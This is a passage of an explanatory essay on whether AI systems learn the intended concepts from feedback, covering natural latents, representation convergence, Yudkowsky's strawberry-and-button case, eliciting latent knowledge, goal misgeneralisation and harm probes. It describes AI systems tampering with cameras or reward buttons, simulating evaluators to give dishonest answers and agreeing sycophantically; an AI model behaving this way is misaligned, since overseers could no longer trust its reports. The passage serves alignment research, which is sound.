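Suppose Alice explains the flips by the bias and Bob explains them by some latent variable of his own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable also makes the halves independent, it determines Alice's. Each half reveals the bias, so the halves share that information, and Bob's variable must contain all the information they share. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and Alice and Bob can translate perfectly between them.

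They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first half as his latent variable, or the complete record of the second, since either trivially makes the halves independent. Alice can therefore be sure that his variable determines hers only if hers can be recovered from each half alone.

The results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. One example uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips, with every bias equally likely at the start. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side.

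The guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observations, agree on how to divide them into parts, and each have latent variables that explain all the dependence between the parts. The daughter and the care-home system probably don't meet any of these conditions exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that minds will form natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything the parts share, which should suit a mind with limited capacity.

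Even when two minds do share a latent variable, it may not be the one we care about. At the rates given earlier for the period before the new manager arrived, carers wrote "comfortable" for 86 per cent of residents. Suppose that two models learn only from such entries, one per resident, and that each model has its own large sample. Both will find the figure of 86 per cent, which is a natural latent over the entries just as the bias is over the flips. But the figure would be the same if only 10 per cent of residents were in pain and carers wrote "comfortable" for only 5 per cent of those, because

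0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The two models would agree perfectly, and neither could tell how many residents were in pain.

Different kinds of record about the same resident would help, for the reason Dretske gave, but a single note is not enough. At the same rates, reading a resident's note reduces the uncertainty about whether she is in pain only from 0.72 bits to 0.57 bits, so the redundancy condition is far from met. A month of notes and a month of charts might come close to satisfying it, provided their errors were independent.

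### Do models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, and a network that is good enough at many tasks should learn to represent the objects themselves.

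Huh and colleagues' test used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score was the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. Stronger language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or just weak agreement.

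They also found that language models learn which colour words occur in similar contexts, and that the resulting arrangement of colours roughly matches the one people perceive. Co-occurrence of colours in images gives a similar arrangement. This is good evidence that text can carry the structure of something that isn't text.

Later work has weakened the broader claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of items to measure how high the scores went by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but there was still significant agreement across models in which items were neighbours.

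In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that this remaining agreement is coarse. They kept the number of neighbours at ten but increased the number of items to choose from, and the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Both models match a car with another car when there are few cars to choose from, but in a large collection the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall.

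*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more support for the hypothesis. When people wrote detailed captions, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge tended to agree more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). The best pairs of vision and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, these tests used only 1,024 items, so they measured the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues had already found.

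The best recent evidence comes from an experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) that altered what models do. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models, the arrangements of these directions had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match and shuffling the words gave 0.002. They then used some of the words to find a rotation that turned one model's arrangement into another's, and tested it on the words they had left out. They also took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a model trained only on text and added it to a second model's processing of a photograph of a dog. The second model reported an elephant.

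The second model had learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also tried 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions from language models raised the classifiers' scores for the intended object by 23 per cent as much as the classifiers' own directions did. When directions from the classifiers were applied to language models, the figure was 20 per cent. The effect is partial, and about two-thirds of it was shared with related kinds of object, but it shows that the models use the matching directions.

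The world alone may not have produced the match. People had sorted the classifiers' training images into 1,000 categories, so human concepts had shaped the classifiers even without text. Vision models trained without such labels shared some structure with language models in their activations. But in the directions that affect output, their agreement with language models scored 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for partly randomised networks. Some of the match may therefore depend on learning to sort things as people do.

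Language models can also represent a question in similar ways and then process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. Networks with random weights were also more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. A high similarity score can therefore reflect the networks' shared design rather than anything they have learned about the world.

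### Agreement about what?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even strong convergence would not establish what a model's states represent. Convergence does not solve the problem of error illustrated by the frog snapping at dirt. Suppose two models both respond to a horse in bad light as they do to a dog. Their agreement doesn't show whether the response is a mistake or whether horses in bad light are part of what the state represents. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the system uses the state, since on many theories a state's function helps determine what it represents.

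Agreement between models that learned from the same writing is especially weak evidence that their value concepts pick out properties of the world, because the models could have converged on patterns of description. Models trained only on the books of doctors who bled their patients would probably agree that bleeding was a treatment, but their agreement would not show that it helped anyone. Similarly, two language models may have similar concepts of harm because both learned how people report it.

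Agreement between a text model and an image model does more to rule this out, since a photograph of a wound doesn't repeat what a doctor wrote about it. But many value concepts have no such independent source. Pictures can show injuries and tears, but rarely whether somebody consented to an operation or kept a promise. Huh and colleagues concede that an image could hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

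If the coarseness that Koepke and colleagues found extends to value concepts, different models would all distinguish torture from a birthday party but could still differ on the resident who enjoys weekly calls from an impostor. Theories of wellbeing differ on finer cases like hers. None of these experiments tested value concepts, so this is only an extrapolation.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that images people preferred for a caption were closer to a language model's representation of that caption than images they rejected. These preferences were about which picture suits a caption, and a model that matches them can still differ from people on what is good for someone.

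### Are human values a natural abstraction?

Wentworth considered the optimistic case in a 2020 essay, *Alignment by Default*. If human values are a natural abstraction, a model trained only to predict will form a concept of them, because people's values help explain what people do. Developers could then direct a system towards this concept with a modest number of labelled examples, because the system would already have the concept. Wentworth thought this plausible but unlikely to be enough, and put the chance of getting an aligned AI this way at about 10 per cent.

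Demski described the danger of learning the process behind the feedback instead of the intended concept, and this danger applies to labels too. Suppose an inspector labels residents as well or unwell, and is wrong at random in 5 per cent of cases. With 20 labels, the chance that all are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, and in that case "well" and "what the inspector would call well" fit them equally. With 200, some will almost certainly be wrong, and only the concept of the inspector's verdict will fit them all, so more labels would favour the wrong concept. A strong preference for simple concepts might counteract this, if wellbeing is simpler than the inspector's habits and the learner treats the mismatches as noise.

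Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic views about alignment, doubts that different minds would share the same concepts of value. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, since that concept helps any mind predict the natural world. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. His example is "easy to understand". People call a thing easy when it takes them little effort, but an AI might have nothing like effort and might instead classify problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective, and many do seem to be, because people care about their own pains and pleasures and about having some control over their futures.

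Wentworth agrees that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do, but replies that it might still form the concept to predict people, just as a zoologist can have a concept of what bats find easy to hear. This reply is fairly persuasive for language models, because their training text is full of people finding things easy, painful or unfair. Those concepts would help a model predict such text even if nothing in the model corresponds to effort or pain. Whether the model's behaviour would serve what people value is again a separate question.

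The theory of natural latents has so far done little to settle the dispute. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for usually illustrating it with volumes of gas, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty", "beauty" or "goodness". The criticism is fair, since the mathematics is easiest to apply to examples that have little to do with values. All the parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so temperature clearly satisfies redundancy. Nobody has said what the corresponding parts would be for goodness. The post proposes a broader list of test cases, but the most abstract are monogamy and consciousness, and goodness is not included.

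Readers of the post suggested adding honesty, and their discussion shows why such concepts are difficult. An ant trap makes ants carry poison home as if it were food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. A wartime ambush is deceptive, but it seems different from luring enemies into a trap with a white flag. One reader argued that "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad. If that is right, a mind could predict every effect of a deception and still not know whether people would call it dishonest, unless it also had a good model of what they condemn. At least the evaluative part of "harm" may work the same way.

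### New cases and alien concepts

Two minds that have agreed on every case so far may still extend a concept differently to new cases. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Miles uses this point to criticize a proposal for avoiding the problem of values. The proposal is to train an AI to answer plain factual questions about its plans, such as whether a diamond will still be on its pedestal, and let people judge the plans. Miles objects that some plans will lead to situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. How people revise a concept depends on what they care about, so factual questions and answers about ordinary situations don't contain enough information to predict the revision.

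Suppose the care-home system proposes an implant that leaves a resident's pain as intense as before but stops her from minding it. "Will she be comfortable?" sounds like a factual question, and her daughter has answered it easily for years. Now the daughter has to decide whether comfort matters to her because of how a sensation feels or because of how much her mother minds it. The system could ask her, but it would then be learning about her values after all. Miles's argument is informal and unproved. It is most convincing for concepts like comfort, which people use partly to decide what to do, and less so for concepts like the position of a diamond.

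An AI's concepts might also differ from ours from the start. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches sources such as medical records, weather reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be a disease nobody has named, or something no combination of our words describes. Cappelen and Dever add that an AI that produces English could still have concepts unlike ours, because it could use our words to express contents of its own.

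An AI's words could also get their meaning in an unfamiliar way. GPT-3 learned much of its language from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility that the way the archive extracts and stores text helps determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They don't present this as a theory, and they say any such account must explain why the process would produce meaning at all. Even if the archive did play this part, GPT-3's sentence might still be about snow, since an unfamiliar process could produce a familiar meaning.

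An AI with alien concepts might lack the concept of harm, in which case people could not give it a rule against harming people in exactly those terms. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking instead for one of the AI's own concepts that is suitably related to ours, for instance because facts about human flourishing determine what the concept applies to. People might also learn the AI's concept, but they would first need to know what fixes its meaning.

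A related concept may be a poor substitute. Suppose the care-home system has no concept of being unwell, but has found a factor that combines pain, boredom and a shortage of staff and predicts very well who will go to hospital. Telling the system to keep this factor low would protect most residents most of the time. But a resident in severe pain might have a low score because she had plenty of company and the home was well staffed, and the system would have no reason to treat her pain.

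## Can feedback teach a model to track outcomes rather than reports of outcomes?

If the care-home system has learned a poor substitute for the concept of being unwell, its developers can try to correct it with feedback. An inspector could read the residents' files and label each resident "well" or "not well", and the developers could train the system to match her labels. Whether this teaches the system anything about wellbeing depends on which residents the inspector labels and what she knows about them.

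At the rates given earlier for the period before the new manager arrived, 100 residents fall into four groups:

| | Entry reads "comfortable" | Entry reads anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Resident is comfortable | 76 residents: well on both readings | 4 residents: well on the world reading, not well on the report reading |
| Resident is in pain | 10 residents: not well on the world reading, well on the report reading | 10 residents: not well on both readings |

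Correct labels for the 86 residents with accurate entries fit both readings, so only labels for the 14 with inaccurate entries can favour one over the other. If the inspector examines those 14 residents, her labels favour the world reading. If she only reads their entries, she labels the ten who are in pain "well" and the four who are comfortable "not well", which favours the report reading.

### Strawberries and buttons

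Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes an AI that has to learn the goal of getting a strawberry onto a pedestal. One person puts objects on the pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. Another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press is the end of a causal chain:

strawberry → strawberry on pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller classifies it → button pressed.

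The designers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, but other concepts also sort the examples well, such as "thing that makes the labeller think of a strawberry" and "event that ends with the button being pressed". Once the AI can act for itself, it could make a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, or a small robot that presses the button. Either way, the AI would get the same feedback as it would for a real strawberry.

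This is the distality problem again, but now training favours the wrong link in the causal chain. A strawberry affects the label only through the labeller and the button, so an accurate model of the labeller already accounts for the strawberry's effect, along with influences unrelated to strawberries. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains that label. A learner trained only for accuracy should predict that a positive label is more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor.

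The problem may stay hidden during development. An AI that understands fruit but not people can best predict the labels by using the concept of a strawberry. If it later comes to understand the labeller, it can predict the labels better by modelling what she would judge to be a strawberry, and its concept may change after its designers have stopped checking it.

Yudkowsky considers having the AI ask which concept the designers meant. It would have to ask in words, because if it tested the hypotheses by pressing the button itself, the result would always support the button hypothesis. Designers could also forbid the learned concept to depend on the AI's model of the labeller. The concept might then still include that model indirectly, through very complicated "properties of the strawberry" that amount to a description of the labeller's psychology. Limiting the concept's complexity could help,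 and Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless for machine learning.

### What twenty wrong labels cost

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an ideal learner. In a home with more careful carers, only 20 of 1,000 entries might be false. If an inspector copies every entry, her labels match the records in all 1,000 cases and the residents' condition in 980. The calculation also assumes that the system can work out each resident's true condition from the rest of that resident's file, which favors the world reading.

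The hypothesis "label equals record" gives every label a probability of 1, so the logarithm of its total probability is 0. The hypothesis "label equals outcome, with a 2 per cent error rate" gives each correct label a probability of 0.98 and each wrong one 0.02. Its score is

980 × ln 0.98 + 20 × ln 0.02 ≈ −19.8 − 78.2 = −98 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The gap is 141 bits, which makes the labels about 4 × 10⁴² times as probable if they follow the record. A Bayesian learner would still prefer the outcome only if it had begun by thinking that hypothesis more likely by a larger factor than this.

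The outcome hypothesis might overcome a factor of that size if its description were short enough. If every extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its initial probability, the outcome hypothesis needs to be only 142 bits shorter than its rival, about the length of 18 characters of plain text. But "what the entry reads" is probably the shorter description, since the system can simply look the entry up.

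Better labels help more than additional ones. The gap falls to 11 bits with one wrong label in 1,000 and a matching error rate, but rises to 1,414 bits with 10,000 labels of the original quality. If no labels are wrong, both hypotheses fit perfectly with an error rate of zero, and the choice between them depends on the learner's initial bias.

The errors matter because the record predicts them. If all the entries were accurate and the inspector hit the wrong key 20 times at random, both hypotheses would miss the same 20 labels and so fit the data equally well. But whether an error is random depends on what the learner can detect, as the banana peel shows.

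Neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners. Training produces one set of weights without comparing every possible hypothesis, and developers often stop it before the network fits every label. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that networks learn simpler functions earlier in training, and experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its mistakes. So a network might treat 20 wrong labels as noise and still learn about residents. Harris and colleagues expect this to work less well for systematic errors, where a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, explains many labels at once. Copying the entry is also a simple rule that explains many labels.

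### The reporter and the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) concentrates on the case where the labels are perfect and only the learner's bias matters. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the AI called the predictor takes a plan and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the forecast and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Under some plans, a thief would take the diamond, but the camera would have been tampered with and would still show it in place. The predictor could forecast that false picture correctly only if something inside the predictor reflected the tampering, so in a sense it would know that the diamond was gone. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in cases like this.

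The obvious method is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match in every case where people judge correctly, but differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

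Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, as Yudkowsky argued. Christiano and colleagues accept this but think developers can reduce the errors. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, have another AI point out what the person may have missed, and recheck any label with an unusually large effect on the reporter. If training favoured the direct translator when labels were perfect, it would still do so with a few errors. In the numerical example, an initial preference of 12 bits for the outcome would outweigh one wrong label in 1,000.

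Most of their proposals therefore try to create such a preference by penalising some feature of the human simulator:

| What training penalises | Why this could favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It translates a few concepts and needs no full model of a person | If the predictor represents the world atom by atom, translation may be more complex than a model of a person |
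| Computing time | It can reuse work the predictor has already done | Searching a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
| Reliance on late steps of the predictor's computation | The predictor settles what happens to the diamond before it settles what the camera shows | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will go ahead |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | A single underlying situation makes its answers consistent | A reporter can learn to look consistent on the checks people are able to make |

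These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however a model represents the world, and rejected any proposal for which they could imagine a plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50 per cent.

They also limited the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, they want it to reveal that the thing didn't grow on a plant, but they don't expect it to decide whether the thing counts as a strawberry. Similarly, the care-home system could reveal that the man who rings a resident every Sunday is not her son, and leave people to decide whether the calls harm her. The system then doesn't need a complete concept of harm, but it still has to answer questions about sons and telephone calls by reporting what it represents about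 them, not what an inspector would believe.

### Coins at the end of the level

An early experiment showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

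Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent gets little of the intended reward R in new conditions because it competently pursues some other reward R′. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. The training levels varied a great deal, so the agent learned to play well, but it didn't learn what the reward was for.

Different parts of the agent's network had different goals. An actor chose moves, and a critic estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the actor kept moving it right, through the wall, in all 114 trials. Until then, touching the wall and going right had been equally good substitutes for getting the coin.

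Later work measured how little of the agent's success was due to the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. An agent that treated the coin as invisible would have run into it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The paper also describes ACE, an algorithm that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. In at least some situations where the standard agent got stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

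Changing the training levels is a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. A few cases in which the two goals require different actions can therefore have a large effect.

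This is encouraging for the care home only if somebody checks the residents. In CoinRun, the coin itself triggered the reward, wherever it was. If the inspector copies entries, the system earns reward for following the record whenever the record and the outcome disagree. If a doctor examined 2 per cent of the residents, the developers would have a few labels based on outcomes rather than entries. At the rates in the table, 20 examinations would find about three residents with false entries. The developers could find more by choosing residents whose notes conflict with their medication charts. They would also have to hide from the system which residents the doctor had seen. Otherwise, it could fit every label with the rule "what the doctor finds if there is an examination, and what the entry reads if there isn't".

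### Impossibility theorems for honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are causal models with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Here, the utility is the reward the agent gets in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent has the value of that variable when it decides.

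In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether pieces of computer code are correct. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the AI's answer, and E is a human engineer's verdict. The AI gets a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Y can affect the reward only through E, because the developers cannot reward the AI for matching a fact that neither they nor the engineer can observe.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. Formally, the answer y is honest if and only if

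P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the AI observes) for every other possible answer z,

where P gives the AI's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99 per cent success rate is honest but not truthful on the rare occasions when they mislead him. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the truth. It might therefore seem that rewarding true answers would produce an honest AI.

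The difficulty is "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals have exactly the same best behaviour under all the training conditions. If an engineer labels every piece of code in training correctly, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals require different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI with the second goal is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator.

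Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every AI that is optimal for the training reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even where its own best guess is different. Theorem 5.2 shows that if evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

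An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, its best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the care-home system sees only the carers' entries. When an entry reads "comfortable", there is an 88 per cent chance that the resident is comfortable, so "well" is the best guess about both the resident and the inspector's label, and none of the inspector's mistakes are learnable. Now suppose the system can also see a medication chart that makes pain 70 per cent likely, and the inspector ignores charts. The honest answer is then "not well", but "well" still earns more reward, so the extra information that lets the system recognise the inspector's likely mistake also gives it an incentive to answer dishonestly.

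The example also shows that the definition leaves out how confident a system is. Given only the entries, an honest system and one that copies the inspector both answer "well", but the honest one is only 88 per cent sure that the resident is well. Asking for probabilities would reveal this difference. Friedl and colleagues deliberately study plain assertions because people usually get those from language models.

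### How much the theorems rule out

The theorem about learnable mistakes applies only to an AI that gets the highest possible reward. In the home with 20 false entries, a system that knew and reported every resident's true condition would match 980 of the inspector's 1,000 labels. Training it until it matched the other 20 would make it dishonest, but stopping earlier might not. The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's button-pressing robot or a care-home system that changes the form the carers fill in. Researchers study such cases in experiments on measurement tampering.

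The theorem about perfect feedback relies on an assumption that its title doesn't suggest, which is that the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. An agent that matches the evaluator under all conditions is also optimal for truth in training, so the method may produce that agent. This is correct, but it gives no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods have biases. In repeated training runs, for example, CoinRun agents learned to go right. The theorem would not apply to a method with a known bias towards honest agents, or to one that inspects a model's internal activations and rejects evaluation simulators, because neither would be indifferent between optimal agents. The table of penalties lists attempts at such methods, none of which comes with a guarantee.

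For questions of reference, a more important limitation is that Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions make "Is she well?" a question about the resident's condition, and leave open only whether the AI will report its belief about that condition. An evaluation simulator in their model may represent the resident's pain well and still base its answer on something else.

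On the report reading, the system takes "Is she well?" to be a question about her entry, believes that the entry reads "comfortable", and honestly answers "yes". More honesty would not help the resident, because the system already reports what it believes. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave ontology mismatch and reference to later work.

Their argument probably extends to this case. If all the training cases come from the two cells where the outcome and the record agree, feedback cannot determine which variable the system connects with the word "well", any more than it can determine whether the system is honest. But the extension has the same weakness as the original argument, because a model that has read millions of sentences in which people use "well" for how someone is doing does not start out neutral between the two variables. Pretraining might bias the model toward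 the outcome, or it might produce an equally good representation of what inspectors approve.

### Telling the model who will judge

Harris and colleagues tried to use what a model has already learned about evaluators. In evaluation-conditioned training, the feedback is still flawed, but each training prompt describes the person or process that will judge the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training prompts. In the care home, training prompts could mention an inspector who reads only the carers' notes, and later prompts could mention a doctor who will examine the resident.

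In an experiment on news and opinion writing, Harris and colleagues trained a small language model on answers with a strong or moderate slant, either progressive or conservative, and described the slant in the prompt. They then gave the model a prompt describing an unbiased judge and asked for pairs of answers on opposite sides of political issues. The model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions and 49.4 per cent for one trained with the descriptions shuffled. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the descriptions undid a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted answers. The scores came from an AI judge closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected them.

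The other experiment is closer to the care home, because the answers are true or false. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which is wrong about half the time, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The model receives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and s for agreeing with one, where s is the judge's "suggestibility". In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with s set to zero, a value it had never encountered.

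| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user, share of all cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The runs behind the average differed greatly. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to the stated suggestibility. In the other three, it continued to agree with users much as the original model had.

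The rewards help to explain the results. Since s averaged 1, agreeing with a wrong answer brought the same average reward as correcting it. Without a description, the model therefore had almost no reason to choose one over the other, and its initial bias toward agreeing settled the tie. With the description, the model could tell when correction brought a higher reward, which was whenever s was below 1, or about half the time. The training therefore included cases that rewarded the truth over agreement, and the model had to extend a pattern it had already met. In the situation that Friedl and colleagues describe, no evaluator knows the answer in the hard cases, and there is no such pattern to extend.

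Harris and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. First, the descriptions of judges may be inaccurate, and a model may learn the inaccuracies. They reply that it is easier to describe faulty feedback accurately than to give perfect feedback, which seems right for an inspector who only reads notes. Second, a model may disregard a description of an ideal judge because no such judge has ever checked its work. They are unsure how serious the second problem is.

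The method also depends on how the system interprets the description. "A doctor will examine her" improves the system's answer only if it leads the system to consider the resident's condition. A system whose concept of "well" is about records could take the sentence as a hint about what the doctor will write in the file.

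## Do models' internal representations of harm and truth hold up when wording and setting change?

Two systems could interpret "a doctor will examine her" differently and still write the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers look for representations in the systems' activations and check whether each one still works when the wording, language or situation changes. A representation tied to the word "comfortable" should fail when a carer writes "settled, no complaints" instead, but one that tracks comfort should still work.

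### What a probe measures

The standard tool is the probe, and Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, explains how to train one. In the care home it would go like this. The developers have 200 files and know from medical examinations that half of the residents were in pain. They run each file through the model and record the activations at one layer, which is one of the model's successive stages of computation. This gives them a list x of several thousand numbers for each file. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score

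w · x + b

is high for residents in pain and low for the others. The model itself stays the same throughout. Because the score depends on a single direction in the activations, whatever the model encodes in other directions has no effect on it.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always scores negative cases higher than positive ones.

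If the probe does well on these files and badly on files from a second home, the model may have no representation of pain that covers both homes. Or it may have one, but the fitting procedure found a different direction that worked just as well on the 200 files. For example, if the first home used a special form for anyone on strong painkillers, the probe might have found a direction that encodes the form. A probe is also trained on labels, so the same ambiguity arises as with a system trained on an inspector's labels.

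### Requests that look harmful

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, they showed that such probes can fail badly when the test changes. The ranges below cover different models and training sets.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New requests from the training collections | 98.8–100% |
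| Harmless requests from another collection | 79.2–95.2% |
| Harmful requests from two other collections | 0–43.4% |
| Harmful requests rewritten with harmless content | 8–37% |
| The same harmless content in different phrasing | 82.7–100% |

GPT-4o rewrote the requests by keeping the grammar and replacing the harmful part, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the rewritten requests as harmful. They also misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

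The recovery after rephrasing is less impressive than it looks, because the probes tended to label any unfamiliar request harmless, including most of the harmful ones from other collections. They would therefore label a harmless request in unfamiliar phrasing correctly anyway. But this tendency supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the probes had learned the style of particular collections.

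The failure seems to come from the probes rather than from the models lacking a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time. But the requests came from ordinary collections, in which harmful requests also look harmful, so a model that relied on wording could have passed this check.

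Better training data removes part of the problem. Tsatsos used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts with similar words, so wording alone is a weak guide to harm. On types of prompt held back from training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so the activations contained information about harm that word counts did not. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

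Whatever the probes detected, they could still detect it after the model was trained further. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models that developers had made by further training the original. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015.

A probe can also detect a dangerous topic without detecting what someone wants to do with it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At thresholds that caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, the probes also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones.

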